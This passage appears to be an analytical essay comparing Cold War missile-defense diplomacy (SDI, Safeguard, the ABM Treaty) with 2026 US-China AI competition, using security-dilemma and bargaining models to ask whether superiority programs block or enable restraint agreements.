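# Do national AI superiority programs undermine mutual restraint? The evidence from missile defense

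## Missile defense, deterrence and the question for AI

A national AI superiority program is a state-led or state-backed effort whose declared aim is a lasting lead over rivals in artificial intelligence. Governments with such programs sometimes also talk to those rivals about limiting the technology's dangers. The programs may undermine these talks, since a government has less reason to trust any limit signed by a competitor that has promised to win. They may also help the talks, because a government that fears falling behind may be willing to make concessions if the leader will slow down.

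The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) argued for decades over a version of this problem in missile defense. Missile defense, also called anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defense, refers to systems for destroying incoming ballistic missiles or their warheads. American presidents announced several such systems from the 1960s on, and Soviet leaders objected to them. During the dispute, the two governments signed, delayed and abandoned arms control treaties.

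The same problem appeared in AI policy in September 2026. On September 22 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot", and added, as quoted in The Sun Nigeria's *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (2026), "We're going to keep it that way." Two days later he received President Xi Jinping at the White House. They agreed on a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and on a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). What would count as an incident remained unclear (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported dialogue but insisted in a post that it must not "drift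 toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

So within a few days one government claimed a lead, promised to keep it, and agreed to discuss risks with the country it meant to stay ahead of. We can't tell from the order of events whether the boast made the talks harder, helped bring them about, or made no difference. Missile defense is a better case to study, partly because the outcomes are known, but the Soviet objection to it is hard to understand without some background on nuclear deterrence.

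### Why a shield can look like a weapon

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation so destructive that no attack could be worth it. The threat works only if enough of the retaliatory force would survive a first strike, the attack that opens a nuclear war. Planners worried most about first strikes aimed at the other side's nuclear forces, including missile silos, bomber bases and submarines in port. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after such an attack. If both sides have it, neither gains by striking first, and both can wait in a crisis. The leaders of a side that lacks it are under pressure to launch their missiles before an attack destroys them.

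A missile shield looks defensive, but it can threaten a rival because it adds to the effect of a first strike. The shield can destroy in flight the warheads that a first strike failed to destroy on the ground, and both governments care about how many would survive both.

In a hypothetical example, Country B has 1,000 warheads. Country A can destroy 900 of them in a first strike and has a shield that stops 80 percent of whatever B launches.

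| Warheads that reach A | B launches all 1,000 | B retaliates with the 100 that survive A's first strike |
|---|---|---|
| A has no shield | 1,000 | 100 |
| A's shield stops 80 percent | 200 | 20 |

In general, the number that arrives is $N(1-d)(1-k)$, where $N$ is the size of B's force, $d$ is the share A destroys on the ground, and $k$ is the share of the rest that the shield stops.

The shield cuts the number of arriving warheads by 80 percent in both columns, but that reduction matters more if A strikes first. Suppose A's leaders would regard 100 nuclear explosions on their territory as the end of the country, and 20 as a catastrophe it might survive. Without the shield, A faces ruin whether it strikes first or waits, so it has no reason to strike. With the shield, A still faces ruin if B launches everything, and can escape it only by striking first. A leaky shield therefore protects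 its owner better against retaliation after a first strike, which the owner may never have intended, than against a surprise attack, which is the shield's stated purpose.

A real shield's effect would probably be more lopsided than this, because its stock of interceptors is fixed. Suppose A has 200 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of a hit. If 100 warheads survive, A can fire two interceptors at each, and only about 4 warheads get through. If 1,000 survive, A can fire at only 200 of them and hits about 160, so about 840 get through.

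The example depends heavily on the assumption that A can destroy 90 percent of B's force. Submarines at sea are hard to find, and if half of B's warheads survived, 100 would get through the 80 percent shield, the same number that would have arrived before A built it. B could therefore respond cheaply by hiding or hardening what it already has. This is a countermeasure, a means of defeating a rival's system without copying it. Building more warheads would be expensive, because with losses still at 90 percent, B would need 5,000 to land the same 100. B can't easily agree to cuts, because if it went down to 500 warheads, with the same losses and the same shield, only 10 would arrive.

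Negotiators call this the link between offense and defense, and it is why talks about offensive missiles kept turning into talks about missile defenses. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig found in Soviet documents of the time that Soviet officials in the 1980s believed they could not reduce offensive weapons without limits on missile defenses.

American analysts applied the same reasoning to Soviet missile defenses. Podvig quotes a 1983 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies. The analysts doubted that Soviet leaders would have much confidence in their defenses against a full-scale American attack, but thought those leaders would see "considerable value in reducing the impact of a degraded U.S. retaliatory attack". A degraded attack is one by a force that a Soviet first strike has already reduced, which is the case in the bottom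 right cell of the table. These analysts had no interest in supporting Soviet complaints, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that both sides accepted the logic.

None of this requires bad intentions. Political scientists speak of a security dilemma when steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond. The severity of the dilemma depends on what other weapons the shield's owner has. If A had no means of hitting B's silos, $d$ would be zero and 200 of B's warheads would get through the shield in every case. In 1983 the United States was modernizing its long-range missiles and about to station new missiles in Europe, close to Soviet territory, and Soviet leaders judged the proposed shield together with these other programs.

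### Restraint agreements and verification

In a mutual restraint agreement, rivals each accept limits on what they develop or deploy, on condition that the others do too. The standard example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted limits on their missile defenses. A country that stops testing a weapon unilaterally, as the Soviet Union did with anti-satellite weapons in August 1983, shows restraint without having an agreement.

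By this definition the dialogue and the incident channel of September 2026 don't qualify, because neither government accepted a limit on anything. An understanding from November comes somewhat closer. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But that concerns how armed forces use the technology and leaves both countries free to build whatever they like. The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI just before the General Assembly. Neither China nor the United States signed, and a restraint agreement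 would have little effect without the two leading rivals.

Verification is how each party to an agreement checks that the other is keeping to it. In the 1970s, countries verified arms control treaties partly by satellite, which was possible because missile silos are large, fixed in place and easy to recognize. Verification gets much harder when the parties can't say precisely what they are limiting.

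The talks on anti-satellite weapons show how this can go wrong. *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (Bateman, 2023) recounts that American and Soviet negotiators held several rounds in 1978 and 1979 and failed because they disagreed about what to constrain. The difficulty was partly physical, because a device that can hit a satellite has most of the capabilities needed to hit a warhead in space. Donald Kerr, the head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, observed in 1983 that many of the advanced technologies for the two purposes were "virtually indistinguishable". A limit on one would therefore also restrict the other, and an inspector who found the hardware couldn't tell from looking at it which rule applied.

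Pentagon officials in the early 1980s went further and argued that nobody could verify an anti-satellite agreement. It's hard to know how much weight to give this argument. They may well have been right about the engineering. But according to Bateman, the leading figures in their administration were openly skeptical of arms control in general, and people who don't want a limit have a motive to conclude that it can't be verified.

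### Announcement, program and capability

Arguments about superiority programs often go wrong because people use one word for three things: an announcement (what a government says it will do), a program (the money and organization it commits), and a capability (what it can field).

President Ronald Reagan's missile defense effort is the clearest case of a government announcing a goal before it had an agency or a plan for a particular system. In a speech on March 23, 1983, Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The White House did not establish the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which its critics called Star Wars, until January 1984.

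The announcement had effects anyway. Within days the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused the United States of seeking the ability to strike first. In August he declared the halt in anti-satellite tests, and Soviet diplomats proposed a treaty banning weapons in space. Historians disagree about how much of this the speech caused. Bateman attributes the new Soviet interest in anti-satellite limits mainly to the overlap in technology, because such limits would also have held back a future shield. Podvig regards the August proposals as a continuation of earlier Soviet efforts, and reports that neither the political leadership nor the military had yet grasped how large the American program would be. Podvig works from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a defense industry adviser in the Communist Party's Central Committee. These internal papers deserve more trust than an inference from timing, so the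 proposals are weak evidence of what an announcement can do. The accusation about a first strike is better evidence, because it directly answered a speech that had no program behind it.

SDI never produced a working missile shield. Its managers eventually settled on a design called Brilliant Pebbles, a large number of small interceptors in orbit, each with its own sensors. All three tests of the system between 1990 and 1992 failed to some degree, and President Bill Clinton cut the funding after taking office in 1993. Any effect SDI had on Soviet diplomacy must therefore have come from the announcement, the program, and Soviet guesses about what might one day come of them.

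On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their writing. The new term covers exactly what American law already defined as AI, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The order is an example of an AI announcement on its own, since it changes vocabulary but funds no research and adds nothing to what the country can field. A foreign ministry that reads it alongside the UN speech may still draw conclusions about American aims.

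### The missile defense record in brief

The main episodes, with the dates from 1983 on following Bateman except for the signing of START, are these:

- 1969: President Richard Nixon announced Safeguard, a system to protect American missile silos.
- 1972: The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty.
- 1983 and 1984: Reagan gave the March speech, and the White House set up SDI the following January.
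- January 1985: The two governments agreed to hold parallel talks on long-range nuclear weapons, on intermediate-range ones, and on space and defensive arms.
- October 1986: Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, came close to agreeing on the abolition of nuclear weapons at a summit in Reykjavik, Iceland. They left without a deal because Gorbachev wanted SDI confined to the laboratory and Reagan refused.
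- 1987: Gorbachev stopped making a deal on intermediate-range missiles wait for one on SDI, and in December the two leaders signed the treaty that eliminated that class of ground-based missile.
- 1989: The Soviet government dropped a similar condition for START, the treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons, which the two countries signed in 1991.
- 1993: Clinton turned missile defense back toward interceptors on land.
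- 2002: President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty.

People draw opposite lessons from this list. SDI wrecked a deal in 1986, but the Soviet Union signed a major treaty fourteen months later, while SDI was still running.

### How far the comparison goes

Both cases involve a declared technical lead that a rival fears. SDI fits this description imperfectly, because Reagan's stated purpose was protection and at Reykjavik he promised to share the research results with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev didn't believe him, remarking that the Americans would not even share their milk factory technology. Reagan had also long complained that the ABM Treaty restricted American technological advantages, and his administration refused limits on military activity in space largely because the United States was ahead there. A Soviet official could reasonably conclude that the Americans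 wanted a lasting lead, despite Reagan's assurances. Trump has stated that goal outright, so Chinese officials have less to infer.

Historians of missile defense can use open archives to compare what Soviet leaders said in public with what they wrote to one another. Outsiders studying Chinese views of American AI programs have mostly public statements, and comparable archives won't be open for a long time.

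UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew the same parallel at the General Assembly on the day Trump spoke. He urged the AI powers to open a dialogue and recalled that Cold War rivals "came to recognise the need to manage shared existential risks". The Express Tribune's *Trump says US will henceforth call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) also reports that Trump repeated in his speech an earlier claim that warnings about AI are a hoax. This weakens the parallel, because Reagan and Gorbachev both believed the danger of nuclear war was real, even though they disagreed about almost everything to do with SDI.

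The main weakness of the comparison is that AI is general-purpose and missile interceptors are not. A country that gives up interceptors gives up very little else. The same AI model can write software, tutor a child or help plan a military operation, so limiting the dangerous uses is likely to limit some ordinary ones too. Some Soviet officials, though, worried less about SDI's shield than about the sensors and software the program might produce along the way, and the general technological gap these could open. But those were side effects of SDI, whereas wide usefulness is the main reason for building AI. There is also no agreed measure of an AI lead comparable to the number of warheads that would get through a missile defense, which makes it harder for either side to say how much of a lead would be too much.

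The other half of the problem is that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is largely owned by private companies. When Trump posted the renaming order, its second page had signatures from figures at Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia next to his own. These companies had customers, investors and models in use before the order and would have them without it. A president could not end frontier AI by cutting federal funding, as Clinton could with the plan for interceptors in orbit.

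## Two arguments: programs that close off agreement and programs that buy it

The foreclosure argument is that superiority programs close off agreement, and the leverage argument is that they help bring it about. Each depends on a series of claims about how governments behave, and fails if any of those claims is false.

### The security dilemma

Both arguments start from the security dilemma, in which the steps a country takes to protect itself make other countries less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with home security, where a homeowner can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. Countries often have no such option. Britain before the First World War needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that big could also raid another country's coast or cut off its trade, whatever the British intended.

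Jervis modeled the problem with two games in which each side either holds back or arms. In the Stag Hunt, each side's first choice is that both hold back, and each arms only out of fear that the other will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side would most like to arm while the other holds back, so it is tempted to arm as well as afraid not to. A government that declares it wants a lasting lead has more or less announced that it is playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Reassurance might be enough to solve a Stag Hunt, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma, holding back makes sense only if the game will go on for many rounds and each side can see what the other is doing.

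The severity of the dilemma depends heavily on what happens to a side that holds back alone. A state that could survive the other side's cheating can wait for clear evidence before it responds. Jervis illustrates this with the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States had a large enough margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought that coming second meant almost certain catastrophe.

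Jervis argued that technology matters too, specifically whether attacking is easier than defending and whether a rival can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike, even states that are content with what they have will arm, and may strike first. All states can be secure at once if defense has the advantage and the weapons can be told apart. Jervis classed city defenses as offensive because they can make a first strike safer for the attacker, and he cited the ABM Treaty as a rare agreement to restrict weapons that are useful for attack.

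With AI, it is hard to tell the weapons apart. AI's military and civilian uses are often functionally identical, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on competition over human-level AI. It is less clear whether AI favors attackers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts fear AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, while others expect countermeasures to defeat any such attempt.

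### The foreclosure argument

The argument has four steps:

1. The announcement makes the rival more afraid.
2. The rival builds up, either by matching the program or by finding ways to offset it.
3. The announcing government has promised its own public a win, and can't accept limits without breaking the promise.
4. The deals that both governments would have accepted therefore disappear.

The obvious objection to the claim about fear is that a state has little reason to believe what a rival says if the rival faces no penalty for saying it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) showed this formally for a simple case. One state decides how much to demand, and the other may first announce what it would fight for. If the announcement carries no penalty, the second state will say whatever brings the smallest demand, however willing it really is to fight. The first state knows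 this, so it learns nothing from the announcement and demands what it would have demanded anyway. Something similar happened in July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

A promise to win at AI may alarm a rival even though almost any leader could gain at home by making it. Fearon's result that such talk should frighten nobody holds only if the words themselves don't change anyone's payoffs, and a superiority announcement often commits money, an agency and the leader's reputation. The rival's planners also read it with suspicion, and Jervis observed that a state already inclined to see an adversary reacts faster and more strongly. If being exploited would be ruinous, even a small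 chance that the promise is sincere may be enough to make them respond.

The side that announces a program may also fail to see the fear it causes. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally compared the new NATO treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed. By that reasoning, any Soviet complaint about the treaty was evidence of Soviet guilt.

The evidence that frightened rivals build up their arms is mixed. The strategist Colin Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, found very little detailed action and reaction between American and Soviet weapon programs. A major system took about ten years to go from design to deployment, and Soviet industry worked to five-year plans, so neither side could counter a particular program even if it wanted to. Gray quotes Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, who noted that Soviet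 defense budgets had risen whether American budgets rose or fell.

Gray conceded that a large change in total American spending would eventually affect Soviet spending, and that Soviet forces adapted their tactics to specific threats. Those concessions may be enough to support the argument that programs close off agreement. A rival can also block a deal without building anything, by refusing to cut what it has. Country B was in this position in the earlier warhead example.

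The step about public promises has better support. Fearon lists the political damage a leader would suffer at home from backing down among the things that make an announcement believable. A leader who faces serious damage probably means the announcement, and will find it hard to back down for the same reason. Large programs also strengthen the officials who run them. Gray wrote that American policymakers in the 1970s assumed that bigger defense programs gave hard-liners more influence. He thought this was true of the United States but not of the Soviet Union.

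A promise to stay ahead is vague enough that a president could probably sign a limit that locks in a lead and call it a victory. But a rival has the least reason to sign that kind of limit.

Countries can also miss possible agreements because nobody looks for them. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and recommended building, without ever mentioning that both might refrain.

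Still, fear alone doesn't establish that deals disappear. A frightened rival may want a deal more than it did before.

### The leverage argument

Here there are three steps:

1. A rival makes concessions only to avoid something worse.
2. A program makes that worse prospect credible.
3. The program's owner will trade it for the concessions.

A program that its owner will limit or give up in this way is called a bargaining chip.

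The word "only" in the first line is too strong. Jervis described several ways a state can make a rival more likely to cooperate. It can make deadlock worse for the rival, make cooperation more rewarding, or make the rival safer in case someone cheats. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts thought that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. At the Washington naval conference of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, so each gained some safety from the other.

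Jervis also warned that pressure can backfire. A rival can refuse to concede unless deadlock becomes its worst outcome, and over time it is likely to conclude that the state applying the pressure is aggressive. Defenders of leverage can reply with Jervis's own cautions about reassurance. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, with disastrous results, and a state that seems to have no choice but to cooperate invites further demands. This leaves a weaker version of the premise, that some rivals sometimes concede only under pressure.

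Credibility depends on what Fearon calls costly signals, which a state with less resolve or ability would not want to send. Building weapons can qualify, because a government that didn't care much would rather keep the money. But the spending shows only that a government wants the system, not that the system will work. Governments have reasons to exaggerate what their programs can do, and an honest one may be unable to prove its claims without giving away secrets. The reply is that even a modest chance that the system will work may be worth a concession from the rival, although presumably a smaller one.

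The hardest step to defend is the claim that a government would trade its program away. A government that wants a lasting lead seems unlikely to give it up, so a rival that takes the announcement literally will expect nothing in return for its concessions. If the government hints that it would trade the program, the rival may concede nothing and wait for domestic opponents to end it. But a government can trade away part of a program, for instance by limiting deployment while continuing research. Safeguard, which the ABM Treaty restricted in 1972, is the usual example of a bargaining chip that worked.

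Neither side of the debate can easily get around the fact that the money, the jobs and the leader's reputation that make a program credible as a threat also make it hard to give up. A program that nobody is attached to is easy to trade, but a rival won't concede much in return. If a superiority program is ever a good bargaining chip, it is probably for a limited time, after the rival has begun to take it seriously and before its owner can no longer give it up.

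### A bargaining example

Fearon's model can show when a buildup closes off a deal. He asked why states go to war when a settlement could spare them both the losses. The same reasoning applies to racing, provided that racing leaves both governments worse off overall.

Suppose A and B are dividing a stake worth 100, say the political influence that a new technology will bring. Without a deal they race, which costs each of them 10, and both expect A to end up with 50. A therefore expects $50-10=40$ from racing, and so does B. Any split that gives A between 40 and 60 is better for both than racing, and these splits make up the bargaining range. If $p$ is A's expected share and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the costs, the range runs from $p-c_A$ to $p+c_B$. Its width, $c_A+c_B$, is the total the two sides save by not racing and doesn't depend on $p$.

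Now let A fund a program that both agree raises its expected share to 60. The range moves to between 50 and 70. It has shifted ten points in A's favor and is exactly as wide as before. This is the leverage argument at its best, and it is a good reply to anyone who thinks buildups close off deals automatically. (A still has to pay for the program. If that costs more than ten points, A has probably spent more than it can win at the table.)

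Suppose instead that the program convinces A's leaders but not B's. A believes it will end up with 80, while B still believes A will get 50. A now demands at least 70, and B will concede at most 60.

| What the two sides expect A to get by racing | A demands at least | B concedes at most | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 50 | 40 | 60 | 40 to 60 |
| Both say 60 | 50 | 70 | 50 to 70 |
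| A says 80, B says 50 | 70 | 60 | None |

A deal exists only if A's estimate exceeds B's by less than the combined cost of racing, $c_A+c_B$. Here the estimates are 30 apart and the costs total 20, so no deal exists. If racing cost each side 20, both sides would accept any deal between 60 and 70.

Fearon's historical example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, and the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds at even, so the two estimates added up to far more than 100 percent. Russia refused to make real compromises in the negotiations before the war. Japanese leaders knew better than the Russians how good the Japanese army was, but they could not use this knowledge in the talks. The Russians would not have believed a mere assertion, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it.

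Such disagreements may be worse in AI, which has no agreed measure of a lead. Rendall and colleagues note that tests of AI capabilities are often imprecise and fail to measure what they are meant to, so rivals are likely to reach different conclusions about who is ahead. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of such ambiguity, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety.

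The harm governments expect from racing matters as much as their odds of winning. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could end with people losing control of AI. If both governments believed this, they would expect great harm from racing and have a wide range of deals to choose from. A leader who dismisses the danger narrows that range, even if the danger is real.

### When the balance is about to shift

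Two governments can agree completely about the current balance of power and still fail to make a deal if they expect the balance to change. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. A deal exists that both would prefer, but one side will later have a reason to break it, and no higher authority can enforce it.

Suppose the example now has three rounds, each with a new stake of 100. In any round, either side can force an all-out race. The race takes 10 from each side once and settles the shares for that round and every later one. A's expected share from a race is 50 in the first round. Both sides know that A's program will raise it to 80 from the second round on.

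If B forces the race now, it gets 50 a round, for a total of 140 after costs. If B waits, its bargaining position becomes much weaker. A race in the second round would give B only 20 a round, or 30 over the last two rounds after costs, so A would need to offer no more than 30 for those rounds. Even if A gives B the whole stake in the first round, B ends up with only 130, so it does better to race at once.

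This is wasteful, because an even split in every round would have given each side 150. A can sincerely promise that split. But in the second round, A can get 150 by racing and only 100 by keeping the promise, and B can work this out in advance.

Nobody in the example is mistaken or unusually greedy. B fears the terms it will have to accept, not a later attack. Fearon thinks German and Austrian leaders in 1914 had a similar fear about Russia, whose growing army would let it push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have promised restraint, but everyone could see that nobody could enforce the promise.

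Forcing the race could mean a crash program, sabotage or a military strike. Karl Mueller emphasizes in Kreps and colleagues that a government may act simply because it believes a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm it, even if the rival could never have done so.

Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, since states can compensate each other on other issues. Powell (2006) went further and argued that stakes that look indivisible are really commitment problems. Both arguments count against the objection that technological leads leave nothing to divide because only one country can be first. Fearon himself raised a better objection. In *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, he notes that long conflicts often end in negotiated settlements, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they happen because no deal can be trusted.

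States can escape this problem by limiting the source of the future advantage. Suppose A accepts a cap that keeps its later share at 60 instead of 80. B can then count on 70 over the last two rounds, so any first-round offer above 70 makes waiting better than racing. A could end up with almost 160, more than the 140 it would get from an immediate race. The cap makes the rest of the deal believable as long as B can check that A is keeping to the cap, though inspection has drawbacks of its own.

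### Gray's alternative: politics first

Gray thought that arms race theorists paid too much attention to the weapons, and in the early 1970s he published an article titled "The Arms Race Is About Politics". In *Understanding the Arms Race* he traced the Soviet-American competition to a partly geopolitical, partly ideological antagonism, and the particular weapons to each country's own institutions and habits. On this view, hostility both produces superiority announcements and ruins talks, so announcements and failed talks tend to appear together even if neither causes the other.

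Gray had some good evidence. He estimated that Soviet defense spending grew by about 4 percent a year from 1964 to 1982, with little regard to what the United States did. American spending surged after political shocks such as the invasion of South Korea in 1950 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Even the details of American weapons often had little to do with the enemy. The plan for 200 large, land-based MX missiles was a compromise between the Air Force and a senator who didn't want a force that looked capable of a first strike.

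In his 1992 book *House of Cards*, Gray argued that the more reason nations have to fight one another, the less interest they take in limiting their arms. He called this the arms control paradox. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, restates the case and blames Americans for assuming that their opponents share their goals. The end of the Cold War fits this view fairly well. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defense think tank CSBA, recounts that agreements came relatively easily once the ideological rivalry had ended, and that worsening American-Russian relations later helped to undo them.

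But weapons can also affect politics. In a 1958 essay reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists (1987), Samuel Huntington argued that in an arms race each state comes to focus its grievances on the other, and diplomacy gives way to the massing of forces. Gray also admitted that there was almost no direct evidence of the motives behind individual Soviet programs, and that he, like his opponents, was arguing mostly from the hardware.

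His own account of the ABM Treaty raises another difficulty. He thought the treaty suited Soviet planners because it closed off a competition in which they were almost ten years behind. If he was right, an American technical lead helped bring about an agreement between two governments that were still enemies, roughly as the leverage argument predicts.

### What the record should show

The three positions lead to different expectations about what historians will find.

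| Evidence | If programs foreclose deals | If programs create leverage | If politics drives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's internal papers after an announcement | More fear, and plans to respond | The program appears as a reason to concede | Little change, because the hostility is older |
| The rival's offers | Fewer, or with new conditions attached | Concessions it had refused before | Better or worse as relations improve or decline |
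| The owner's conduct | Refuses limits it might once have accepted | Accepts limits on the program in exchange | Accepts limits once relations improve |
| After the owner cuts the program | Agreement gets easier | Concessions dry up | No effect from the cut alone |

A signed treaty is weak evidence on its own. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which also published Gray's 1982 paper, complains that Washington tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If Jervis is right about pressure, a program might also extract a concession this year but convince the rival's leaders over the next ten that they face an aggressor. Historians could then credit the program with providing leverage or blame it for closing off agreement, depending on when their study ends.

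The missile treaty of 1987 shows that SDI had not ruled out every deal, but it doesn't show why the two sides reached this one. Crediting SDI would require evidence that Soviet officials made concessions because of it. If better political relations were the cause, there should be evidence of them other than the treaty itself, or the explanation is circular. Public statements can't settle the question, because a government that wants a rival's program stopped may exaggerate its alarm to win sympathy, or feign indifference to reduce what it must concede in return.

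## Bargaining chips: the Safeguard system and the 1972 ABM Treaty

Safeguard's reputation as the bargaining chip that worked depends on a claim about President Nixon's motives. The usual account is that he started the system and then gave up most of it because Soviet leaders offered something he wanted more.

A government that holds a program as a bargaining chip would keep it if the rival conceded nothing, but would trade it for the rival's concession. A government that wants a program for its own sake would turn down any offer it is likely to get. Some supporters of SDI took that position in the 1980s. The Heritage Foundation's *Why SDI Is No Bargaining Chip*, for example, argued that no conceivable Soviet offer of missile cuts could justify giving it up. A government that is bluffing would drop the program, or fail to finish it, even if the rival conceded nothing.

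Outsiders can't easily tell these cases apart. A president who wants a weapon for its own sake may call it a bargaining chip to win over legislators who support arms control, and a president who is bluffing has to insist that the weapon is vital. The declassified files suggest that Safeguard began as a system Nixon wanted and was close to a bluff by 1971.

### Glassboro and Sentinel

In 1966 the Soviet Union began to build a missile defense around Moscow. President Lyndon Johnson tried to prevent an arms race by putting off full development of an American system, and in January 1967 he wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to propose talks. Kosygin agreed in principle five weeks later, but then nothing happened, as Kieninger (2016) recounts in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*.

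The two men met that June in Glassboro, New Jersey. According to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, a summary of the exchanges, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara used lunch on June 23 to urge limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension, and that he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called them cheaper than defenses. Earlier that year he had told British officials that this reasoning was "obscurantism and misanthropy", according to a record at the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

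Kosygin understood the American argument. According to another British account from the National Security Archive (1967), he granted that a defense on one side leads the other to develop new offensive weapons. But he thought that if every country perfected its defenses, nuclear war would no longer threaten anyone. Reagan told Americans something similar sixteen years later.

Johnson said he had held back to leave room for talks, and asked repeatedly when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin answered that the proposals seemed to cover only defensive systems and that he could not agree to that, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. When Johnson assured him that they covered offensive weapons too, Kosygin turned to Vietnam and the Middle East. According to Kieninger, the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had not authorized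 him to bargain, and Soviet leaders wanted to catch up in missiles first. They may also have disagreed among themselves. In an August conversation on file at the National Security Archive (1967), the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, hinted at a long internal debate about missile defense.

After Glassboro, Johnson approved Sentinel, a thin defense for American cities. In June 1968 Kosygin wrote that he was ready to exchange views on strategic arms "more concretely". In *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, the former Pentagon arms control official David Cooper (2025) treats this sequence as evidence that building defenses gave Johnson leverage, since the Soviets had not offered talks while he held back. The timing fits, but the Soviet missile force was also catching up with the American one, so Kieninger's explanation would also account for the change of mind. Soviet troops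 invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, and Johnson left office before any talks began.

### A system Nixon wanted

Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard in March 1969. He planned up to 12 sites, with 19 radars and several hundred interceptors. The first two sites would protect long-range Minuteman missiles in their underground silos, and later ones would extend the defense to cities. In August the Senate split evenly on an amendment to stop deployment, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the tie-breaking vote against it.

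*The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) collects documents showing that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, initially wanted a limited shield against accidental launches and small attacks, including attacks from China. They did not at first plan to trade most of it away. In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that a ban on missile defenses was "probably not in our interest", because it would make Soviet retaliation for an American first strike more destructive. He thought a president's resolve in a crisis would probably depend on how much damage the Soviet Union could do in return.

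Kissinger was making the earlier warhead calculation from Country A's side, and he privately counted as a benefit what Soviet officials feared.

Kissinger and Nixon also hoped to use Soviet fear of American missile defenses as leverage in negotiations. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. The following April, the American negotiators proposed a package that would cut offensive missiles and limit each side to defending its capital. The Soviet Union already had a system around Moscow. The United States had none around Washington, and Congress was unlikely to pay for one. Burr finds it unclear why Kissinger chose this option. Kissinger may have expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have helped him ask Congress for more Safeguard sites. A few months earlier, Nixon had written that the Soviets would insist on a wider system.

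The Soviet delegation almost immediately accepted Kissinger's offer to limit missile defenses to the national capitals. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird worried that the news would leak and weaken support for Safeguard in Congress. More than a year later, Kissinger told a member of the American delegation, "I can't understand how it happened that we accepted NCA," using the official abbreviation for a capital defense.

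The White House then backed away. In March 1971 it proposed that the United States have four sites and the Soviet Union one, which the Soviet negotiators found absurd. A defender of Nixon could say that the Soviets had accepted only the defensive half of the package, and that he was right not to concede it without getting something in return. Nixon also hoped the new proposal would make them fear a wider American system. But he told his secretary of state that he wanted to bring the position at the talks "in line with our budget requests" as well. To keep Congress funding the bargaining chip, he had his negotiators make an offer they thought the Soviets would never accept. This is one way a program can get in the way of a deal, even when the government intends to use it for bargaining.

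### Defense traded for offense

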